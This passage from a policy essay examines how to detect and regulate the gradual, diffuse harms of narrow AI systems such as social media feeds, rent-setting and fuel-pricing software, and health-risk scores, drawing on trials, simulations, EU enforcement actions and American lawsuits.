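where ρ, the intra-community correlation, is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between communities. The next table uses a ρ of 0.02, which means that 98% of the variation is between people within the same community.

| Who is randomized | People in the trial | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 individuals | 20,000 | 0.040 SD |
| 100,000 individuals | 100,000 | 0.018 SD |
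| 100 communities of 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.081 SD |
| 100 communities of 1 million | 100 million | 0.079 SD |
| 400 communities of 1,000 | 400,000 | 0.041 SD |
| 1,600 communities of 1,000 | 1.6 million | 0.020 SD |

When a trial randomizes whole communities that are already large, adding more people to each one hardly improves its ability to detect small effects. With 100 communities, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.08 SD, however many people live in them. A trial that randomized 20,000 people individually could detect an effect half that size.

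Randomizing whole communities may still be worthwhile if spillovers are large. If spillovers raised a direct effect of 0.02 SD to a total effect of 0.10 SD, a trial of 100 communities would have a better than 90% chance of detecting the total effect, while a trial of 20,000 individuals would probably miss the direct effect. Without spillovers, the community trial would be less likely to detect the effect and would cost much more.

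Platforms have enough users to run the largest of these designs. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that companies have long randomized clusters of connected users when testing their own products, but the academic studies with Meta randomized individuals.

Outsiders have to work on a smaller scale. *The IRL Trial* (2026), an entry in the ISRCTN register of clinical trials, describes a study of pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford, England. The researchers plan to randomize 30 to 36 school year groups, with a target of 4,500 pupils. For six weeks, an app will limit social media to an hour a day in half of the groups and block it from 9 pm to 7 am. If ρ is again 0.02, the trial can detect an effect on anxiety of about 0.16 SD, or a somewhat smaller one with good baseline data. Every school will have both kinds of year group, so pupils in the control groups may be affected through friends and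 siblings in other years. The study is due to end in May 2027.

### Weeks in America and years elsewhere

Hysteresis means that an effect can persist after its cause is removed. In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm on changed people's opinions, but switching it off did not change them back. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare trials of quitting social media to taking the language app Duolingo away from long-time users for a week. Those users would still speak the language they had learned.

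Felton would study the effects of growing up with social media by comparing 16-year-olds who have used it for two years with 16-year-olds who have never used it. The usual trial instead compares people who have used it for years with similar people who stopped a few weeks ago.

Longer use may do more harm, as the college study suggests, but effects can also shrink over time. Felton mentions that people who feel better after quitting may soon return to their usual mood, and the same could happen to people who feel worse after joining.

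There is less evidence on whether location explains the disagreement. American trials are weak evidence of what a feed could do in a country like Myanmar, but weak institutions can't be the whole explanation, because the study of attacks on refugees took place in Germany. Trials outside the United States haven't always found large effects either. *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds* reports an experiment in the weeks before a presidential election in Brazil. People who cut back on WhatsApp saw fewer false rumours, but their beliefs and political polarization changed little.

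CSMaP's *testing the casual impact of social media reduction around the globe* describes a more systematic test, in which more than 8,000 people in 23 countries are planned to reduce their social media use for two weeks. The researchers will check whether the results vary with a country's income, inequality and democratic strength. Each country will have about 350 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.30 SD in any one country. Pooling the countries will give a much more precise average, but any pattern across countries will be based on only 23 cases. Two weeks is also too short to measure the effects of years of use.

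### Ranking or the network

The large claims could be wrong, because investigators look for hatred on Facebook in countries where mass violence has already happened. Suppose 40 countries came online mainly through Facebook and two of them suffered massacres. A study of those two would find plenty of hateful posts, but the other 38 might have had just as many. Looking only at countries that had violence makes it harder to infer how much Facebook added to the risk, though it doesn't undermine the evidence of what the company neglected in Myanmar.

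The large claims could also be true of social media as a whole but not of its ranking. Suppose a society suffers 10 units of harm with engagement-ranked feeds, 7 with chronological feeds and none without social media. Researchers who study outages or the arrival of a platform would correctly measure all 10 units, while those who switch users to a chronological feed would correctly measure the 3-unit difference between the two feeds.

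Several cases suggest the network matters a great deal. Facebook had no ranked news feed when it reached American colleges. Threatening chain messages spread through private messaging in Myanmar, and the rumours in the Brazilian experiment travelled on WhatsApp. If most of the harm comes from letting people broadcast to one another, stricter rules for the ranker would leave most of it in place. Feeds would also be a poor example of the harm a narrow AI system can do, which would weaken the case against exempting such systems.

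Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, explored this possibility with a simulated platform. They created 500 users from the profiles of respondents to an American election survey and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, decide what each user would do. Over 10,000 steps, users wrote posts about news headlines, reposted posts and chose whom to follow. Each timeline held ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five from others.

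Three familiar problems appeared. About 92% of the links between users joined people on the same political side. The top 10% of users had at least three quarters of all followers, and 10% of posts got 90% of the reposts. More partisan users also had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come from the way reposts build a network, not from algorithms. When someone reposts an angry message, some of her followers start following its author, and his next message reaches more people.

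Their basic platform was not quite free of recommendation algorithms, although they describe it that way, because it chose the five posts from unfamiliar accounts for their popularity. Only one of their six modified platforms removed engagement ranking altogether, by showing those five posts in chronological order. The next table compares that version with the basic one. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything.

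| Measure | Basic platform | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of the most popular user | 203 | 56 |
| Gini coefficient for followers | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Gini coefficient for reposts | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Preference for one's own side | Strong | Strong |
| Link between partisanship and influence | Weak | Stronger |

In this simulation, ranking caused much of the inequality in attention but not the political sorting. Removing ranking increased partisan users' advantage, perhaps because extreme posts stood out more among ordinary ones. The simulation therefore supports the view that a chronological feed wouldn't fix every problem, but not the broader claim that ranking hardly matters. The simulated ranking was also cruder than a real platform's.

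The simulation shows who follows whom. It also does not measure harm, because the simulated users can't lose trust in their neighbours or attack them. Political sorting may do less damage than people assume, since reducing like-minded content on Facebook for three months did not change users' attitudes.

### Doubts about simulated users

Language models may generate social networks that are more divided by party than real ones. In *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily* (2024), the generated networks scored 0.52 or 0.64 on one measure of political division, depending on how the researchers generated them, while networks of who follows whom on Twitter scored between 0.33 and 0.42. The paper suggests that the model's training data contained too many discussions of polarization.

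This objection applies to the most important part of Larooij and Törnberg's simulation. If the simulated users choose allies because the model was trained on text that describes Americans doing so, they will sort themselves by party under any feed. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns from two other language models, but those models were probably trained on similar text.

An artificial network can also look right overall but be wrong in its details. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) compares such networks with what survey respondents said about the people around them. Networks with similar levels of political sorting still put the same person in quite different surroundings, and they overstated or understated some groups' contact with Democrats or Republicans.

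Simulated users have passed some tests. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), whose authors include a Meta researcher, describes showing real posts from X to 13,835 artificial users. Adding verified news to their feeds made them engage with news more. A comparable experiment on people had found an effect in the same direction and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. But it is easy to predict that people will engage with more news if they see more of it, and a match over 20 time steps is little evidence about how a network develops over years. The paper recommends using simulations to choose which changes to test on people, which seems the right use for them. Larooij and Törnberg likewise call their own findings a starting point.

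### What would count against the claim

Critics of feeds can answer any null result by saying that the trial was too small, didn't change the feeds of participants' friends, or ran for only a few weeks in the wrong country. Each objection may be fair, but a critic who raises one against every null result holds a belief that no finding could change. A test that would give the same result whether or not the harm existed isn't evidence for either side.

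Weak tests still carry some information. Suppose a regulator thinks a feed is equally likely to raise hostility by 0.02 SD or to have no effect. A trial of 20,000 people has a 29% chance of detecting the effect if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. One null result should lower her confidence in the effect from 50% to about 43%, and four independent ones should lower it to about 23%.

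If individual trials understate the harm feeds do to a society, as critics argue, they may also understate the benefits. For example, people who left Facebook became worse at recognizing real news, and feeds may inform a society better than that result suggests.

To make the claim testable, critics need to state how large the harm is, who suffers it and how soon it should appear. Several findings would then count against it:

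- Trials that change the ranking for whole communities find no larger effect than trials on individuals, despite having enough communities to detect one.
- New users whom researchers assign at random to a ranked or a chronological feed are equally hostile and equally happy several years later.
- Ranking has no more effect in countries with weak institutions and few sources of news than it has in the United States.
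- Facebook's records from 2017 show that its ranker gave anti-Rohingya posts no more views than a chronological feed would have.
- Violence falls just as much when a messaging service without a ranker breaks down as when a ranked feed does.

The last of these would be evidence against blaming the ranker, but not against blaming social media. The finding about Myanmar would remove the best-known example but would not settle what ranking did elsewhere.

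A null result counts against a predicted harm only if it is precise enough to exclude a harm of that size. Suppose critics predict a harm of 0.10 SD, and a trial of 100 communities finds 0.01 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.07. The interval excludes 0.10, so the prediction has failed. With a dozen communities, the same estimate would have an interval from roughly −0.18 to 0.20. That includes 0.10, so the critics could fairly say that the trial had hardly tested their claim.

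## Tests that would register accumulated harm

Coupling criteria are about accidents, so they don't require anyone to say who suffers an accumulated harm or how soon it should appear. A European statute on large online platforms and American injury, nuisance and consumer protection law already cover some of the harm that builds up while software works normally.

### Systemic risk in the Digital Services Act

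Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform takes on extra duties once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires the company to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. These include risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The company must assess risks that arise from the service's design or ordinary functioning, even if nothing malfunctions, and consider how its recommender system influences them. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks.

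The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can find a breach because a company assessed a risk carelessly or did too little about it. It can do so without identifying an injured user, and even if nobody knows how much harm followed. This suits harms that researchers still dispute, but it also means that a finding of breach gives little information about the size of the harm.

In February 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its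 recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

The European Commission reached similar conclusions about Facebook and Instagram in July (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It added that Meta's time limits for teenagers were easy to dismiss and did not meaningfully reduce use. It called for Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make the recommender "less engagement-oriented".

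### The November finding on TikTok's ranking

On 6 November the European Commission turned to what TikTok's "For You" feed selects. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which people who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image receive more of them. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission also objects that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to explicit requests to see less of something. Suppose a girl watches four videos about extreme dieting to the end and then taps "not interested". The Commission's complaint is that the feed gives her tap less weight than her viewing time. Kleinberg and colleagues would say that the feed favours her impulsive self over her reflective one.

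The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a recommendation signal, rely more on stated preferences, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would alter engagement ranking more than any other change the Commission has sought. TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" (Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*).

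TikTok had already assessed this risk, under the name "Concentrated Content", in its 2025 report to the Commission. It conceded that repeated viewing can harm people even when every video follows its rules. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok made the assessment. TikTok gave one set of ratings to a broad category of "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes dangerous challenges and contact with other users. It rated the category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

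Isola's best criticism is that TikTok supported the lower rating with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. TikTok's main safeguard works on different videos, which are allowed but may do harm in long runs. If a boy's feed shows him 60 videos about loneliness in an evening and TikTok removes two for encouraging self-harm, the removals improve its figures, but he has still seen the other 58. A useful test would measure how often users get long runs of similar videos and whether the safeguard shortens them. TikTok didn't state how much repetition it tolerates.

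### How firm the European findings are

All three findings are preliminary. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In its case against X, the fine came about 17 months after the preliminary findings. At that pace, the Commission would decide the TikTok design case in mid-2027, the Meta case at the end of that year and the "For You" feed case in spring 2028, before any appeals. The companies can end the cases sooner by offering binding commitments, but a spokesperson said on 3 September that the Commission had "nothing satisfactory on the table", Eunews reported.

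A court may not uphold the findings. Julian Morgan, in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), agrees that compulsive design is harmful but doubts that a company could have worked out from the words "systemic risk" that it had to switch off autoplay. The DSA does not define addictive design or mention infinite scroll. The Commission has issued guidelines on the protection of minors but not on systemic risks in general, though it could have done so after public consultation. Morgan adds that in a 2025 judgment involving Amazon, the EU's General Court treated systemic risk as large-scale risk to society and declined to adopt the measurable criteria that financial regulators use.

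Dittmer, who writes about Amnesty International's research on TikTok, also wants clearer standards, but for the opposite reason. She complains that enforcement is slow because it starts from the platforms' own reports and leaves regulators to prove those reports inadequate. She wants regulators to set binding design standards and make companies prove, with specific evidence, that they meet them. Both criticisms concern the same gap in the DSA, which requires companies to look for accumulated harm without defining how they should measure it or how much is too much.

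### What an American plaintiff has to prove

Most American cases begin with an injured person. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for the depression and anxiety of a 20-year-old woman called Kaley, who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the jurors had to decide whether compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems and whether defective design had directly caused her distress. They didn't have to find that the apps had created her problems. The companies pointed to abuse at home and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a cause.

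The "substantial factor" test works well when several causes harm one person, but not when one cause slightly harms many people. Kaley had medical records, a therapist and a trial of more than a month. A man who sleeps 20 minutes less each night has no diagnosis, and compensation for his loss would not cover a lawyer's fee. Even if fifty million people lost that much sleep, perhaps none of them could win a lawsuit.

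In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused Google and Meta a new trial. They had invoked Section 230, the federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what users post. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* reports that she thought the law didn't address the companies' design choices, and that she noted the jury had been told repeatedly not to consider content. Both companies plan to appeal. Her reasoning works better for autoplay than for ranking, because someone can judge autoplay without knowing which videos it plays, but a ranking system's function is to choose content.

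### Public nuisance and the settlement with the states

New Mexico came closer to treating the harm as collective. In March, a jury there ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about how safe its platforms were for young users. The state then argued before a judge that Meta had created a public nuisance, a claim that usually concerns things like blocked roads or polluted rivers. Judge Bryan Biedscheid agreed in August and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the damage. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026) reports that the judge compared the harm to factory pollution and said it created a "common, societal burden" on families, schools, hospitals and the police. Meta said it would appeal.

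Biedscheid also ordered Meta to limit teenagers to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, according to Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*. Although the court had recognised a burden on a whole society, he did not order changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

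In late October, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties for unfair and deceptive trade practices, according to the Rio Grande Sun's *NM Judge Orders Meta to Pay State $25B* (2026). Such penalties punish a company for breaking the law, so the sum does not measure any harm its feeds caused.

In August, Meta reached its largest agreement with the states, settling a federal case over claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hidden the risks. It denies the allegations. The settlement is worth up to about $17 billion over ten years, and higher published totals reportedly include a separate deal with Texas. News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026) puts the guaranteed part at $12.1 billion and reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers has approved the deal. Spread over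 ten years, the guaranteed part equals about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year, based on the $201 billion revenue figure in The Iola Register's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement in landmark social media trial*.

For users under 18, Meta must set a default limit of two hours a day, block its apps from midnight to 6 am and offer a feed without personalised ranking. The default limit falls to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar rules, according to WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Tying the lower limit to rules on other platforms partly addresses a problem in the deactivation experiments, where people who left Instagram spent much of the time they gained on other apps. The settlement also pays for an independent research foundation and requires an auditor to judge whether the safety features work. The auditor will need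 to know what would have happened to teenagers without the features, and Meta could provide that evidence only by introducing them at different times for different groups.

The settlement does not end the wider litigation by individuals and school districts. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* reported more than 3,300 addiction cases in California's state courts in June and another 2,400 in federal court.

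### Whether the AI Act's "serious incident" can be gradual

The EU's AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own warning system. Providers of high-risk AI systems have to report any "serious incident", which Article 3 defines as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
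- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Parts of this definition could cover slow harm. "Indirectly" allows for a chain of causes, and a system that discriminates a little in every decision could breach fundamental rights without any dramatic event. But the health clause concerns serious harm to a person, so a small loss to each of 50 million people doesn't meet it, even if the total is large. Providers must also normally report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, which assumes that there is a particular day on which they can become aware of it.

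A recital explaining the Act's ban on manipulative and exploitative AI mentions harms that "may be accumulated over time", but the incident definition does not. A court could still interpret the definition broadly enough to include such harms, though a company deciding what to report would have little reason to do so.

Most feeds probably fall outside the AI Act's reporting duty. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed listing the recommender systems of very large social media platforms as high-risk, but the final Act left them out. One of its recitals leaves AI inside very large platforms mainly to the risk assessments required by the Digital Services Act. European AI law therefore relies on platform law to detect the harm that feeds do in normal operation.

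### Four additions to a coupling test

A regulator who already scores systems on coupling and worst-case damage could add four tests. None of them depends on a component failing.

Total exposure is the number of people a system affects multiplied by how long it affects them. If N people each spend t hours a year with a system that does harm h per hour, the total is

H = N × t × h

The DSA's threshold is based only on the number of users. If 50 million people check a weather app for a minute a day and watch a video app for an hour a day, the two apps have the same number of users, but the video app has 60 times the exposure.

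The value of h is usually unknown and may change over time, so exposure is a reason to look for harm but a poor basis for estimating it. Exposure is also a poor reason to demand proof of safety. Suppose a regulator would act if an app's 50 million users together lost 10,000 years of healthy life a year because of it. That is less than two hours per user per year, and no feasible trial could rule out a loss that small. If high exposure alone placed the burden of proof on companies, every popular product would fail to meet it.

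Divergence is the gap between what a system optimizes and what people would want after thinking about it. An analyst can measure it by asking a random sample of users about items the system chose and comparing their answers with the system's scores. Milli and colleagues did something similar on Twitter and found that users wanted the political tweets picked by the ranking algorithm less than those in a chronological feed. The sample also has to include people who are affected by the software but never use it, because a landlord may be happy with a program that raises his tenants' rent.

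Reversibility is the share of the harm that disappears after the system stops. It differs from correctability in Williams and Yampolskiy's schema. A platform can replace its ranker in minutes, but the experiment on X suggests that opinions may not move back. Researchers could test reversibility by removing the system from a random group and measuring how much of the original difference remains after six months or a year. If 80% remained, preventing the harm would matter far more than being able to turn the system off quickly.

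The fourth test applies to the operator rather than the software. Before launch, the company sets aside comparison groups that will go without the system, or use a tamer version, for years. It registers the outcomes it will measure and gives outside researchers the data. Twitter kept nearly two million accounts on chronological feeds, so keeping comparison groups is practical. For harm that spreads between people, the groups should be whole towns or school networks, and the comparison must start before anyone has used the system. A company can pass this test with a harmful product, which is acceptable if the harm then shows up in the results. The test is therefore a sensible condition for a safe harbor like the one Aguirre proposes for limited systems.

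### Six narrow systems compared

The next table applies the four tests to a social feed and five other systems. The entries are rough judgments. The table includes television scheduling because networks chose programmes to maximize audiences long before AI became a concern.

| System | Exposure | Divergence | Reversibility | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media feed | Billions of people, often daily | Moderate, higher for politics | Doubtful for opinions and followed accounts | New users or whole communities |
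| Rent-setting software | Millions of tenants, every month | High for tenants | Partial, since rents can fall but people who moved may not return | Buildings or cities that adopt at different times |
| Fuel-pricing algorithm | Most drivers, small sums | High for drivers | High for prices | Stations that adopt at different times |
| Health-risk score based on cost | Many millions of patients, rare decisions | High for people who get too little care | Low for missed treatment | Later health of patients with equal scores |
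| Chess engine | Millions of players | Very low | High | Hardly needed |
| Television scheduling | Hundreds of millions of people, hours a day | Moderate | Doubtful for habits and politics | Towns that received channels at different times |

The health-risk score is the clearest case of harm from an accurate system. American hospitals and insurers use such scores to choose patients for extra care, and industry estimates suggest they cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). It predicted patients' future medical costs as a stand-in for need, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. But less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care, so the score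 made them look healthier than they were.

Among patients with scores high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%. Hardly any patient could have noticed the problem alone, because patients don't see the referrals they didn't get. A coupling test would also have missed it, because the score affects one patient at a time and a doctor can override it.

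Rent-setting software recommends prices to landlords, and some products use private data from competing landlords to do so. Calder-Wang and Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, estimated that coordination through such software added an average of $25 a month to the rent of about 4.2 million American homes, or roughly $1.3 billion a year. The White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024), in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, estimated $70 a month and $3.8 billion for 2023. Both estimates depend on models of what rents would have been with more competition, and the gap between them is a fair guide to their uncertainty. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, the best-known supplier, in 2024, and in November 2025 it proposed a settlement that would restrict the company's use of landlords' private data.

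The German fuel market shows how late such harm can appear. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues studied petrol stations there after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In a 2020 version of the paper, stations with local competitors raised their margins by about 9% after adopting the software. In markets with only two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted it and didn't rise if only one did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, so a six-month trial would have missed it. The delay suggests that the algorithms gradually learned not to undercut each other. If the original margin was 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would add about €1.10 to the price of filling a 50-litre tank, which few drivers would trace to software. The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software from changes in how they set prices,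 so they may have misclassified some.

A chess engine passes such tests easily. It searches for the best move, which is what its user wants, and she can stop using it without lasting effects. A chess website that chose opponents and puzzles to keep people playing past midnight would not pass so easily, even if it used the same engine. What a product optimizes therefore matters more here than how capable its software is.

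Television fails more of these tests than one might expect of such a familiar technology. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared Italian towns that could receive Silvio Berlusconi's entertainment channels early with towns that got them later. People with early access were more likely to vote for his party when he entered politics in 1994, and the difference lasted for five elections. The study also found signs that early viewers became less civic-minded, which matters here because voting for Berlusconi is not a harm in itself. Like studies of Facebook's arrival, it is limited to measuring the effect of access and doesn't measure the effect of scheduling programs for large audiences.

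### Would they catch every mass product?

Five of the six systems fail at least two of the tests, and a sceptic could add breakfast cereal, football and romantic novels to the list. The exposure test alone would certainly flag all three. The divergence test should remove many such cases, because most people who stay up late with a novel are glad afterwards that they read it. That test can go wrong when people disagree about what they want or misreport it, perhaps because they are ashamed of liking something.

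There is also a case for flagging television. Governments have long limited its advertising, restricted what it shows before children's bedtime and set rules on political balance, partly because it reaches so many people for so long. A ban or licensing requirement would be an unreasonable consequence of failing the tests, but a duty to measure harm is easier to defend, with stricter rules only after someone finds it.

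A measurement of accumulated harm has to include benefits. People who left Facebook before the 2020 election became worse at recognising real news, and a pricing algorithm may fill empty flats by lowering rents when demand is weak. A regulator who adds up every small loss but treats each small benefit as trivial will conclude that almost everything popular is harmful.

### What can be known before launch

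Much of this evidence comes too late to prevent the harm it measures. The philosopher David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change when its effects are hardest to foresee, and that by the time the effects are clear, people depend on it.

The four tests differ in how early they can give results. The health-risk score would have failed the divergence test before any hospital used it, because the records used to train it already contained both costs and illnesses. Exposure is easy to forecast for a company with billions of users. Reversibility is harder to predict, although early trials give some indication. Long-term comparison groups give no results until the system has been running for years.

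Regulators can sometimes act on the early signs. In 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people with points for watching and liking videos. The Commission objected that TikTok had not first assessed the risk of addiction, as the DSA requires for such a feature. Within months TikTok promised to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made the promise binding. The Commission did not have to wait for users to be injured, but as a result the case does not show whether the scheme would have injured them.

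A staged launch is the best available compromise for detecting slower effects. A company could introduce a new ranker in a random half of 200 towns and wait two years before extending it to the rest. Two years would have been long enough to detect the rise in German fuel margins, but would probably be too short to detect distrust between neighbours. Competitors who did not wait could also take the market in the meantime.

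### Leaving it to ordinary law

A stronger objection is that none of this belongs in AI law. Limits on computing power would not have covered the health-risk score, which takes very little computing power. The DSA already covers feeds, competition law covers landlords who share data, and discrimination law covers unequal care. If a regulator of advanced AI also had to supervise petrol prices, it would do both jobs badly.

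Much of this is right. The changes that would have helped most were specific to each system: a different target for the health score, older data for the rent software, and less weight on viewing time for the feed. People who know housing or medicine are better able to find such changes than people who know about computing limits.

But ordinary law has gaps where the harm is most diffuse. Competition law mostly forbids agreements between rivals, so if two petrol stations' algorithms separately learn to keep prices high without the owners communicating, the owners may have broken no law. The DSA applies only in the EU, and its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks cover only very large online platforms and search engines. Section 230 and the First Amendment stopped a New Mexico judge from ordering changes to the ranker even after he had found a public nuisance.

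The effect of any exemption for narrow AI therefore depends on its wording. An exemption only from licensing or computing limits would leave platform, competition and consumer law in force, and legislators could fill the gaps there. But if the exemption classed narrow systems as low-risk for every purpose, a company could cite it to resist the duties that have started to produce evidence. TikTok's "For You" feed would qualify because its task is narrow, and nobody would then be required to measure how many sad videos it shows in a row.
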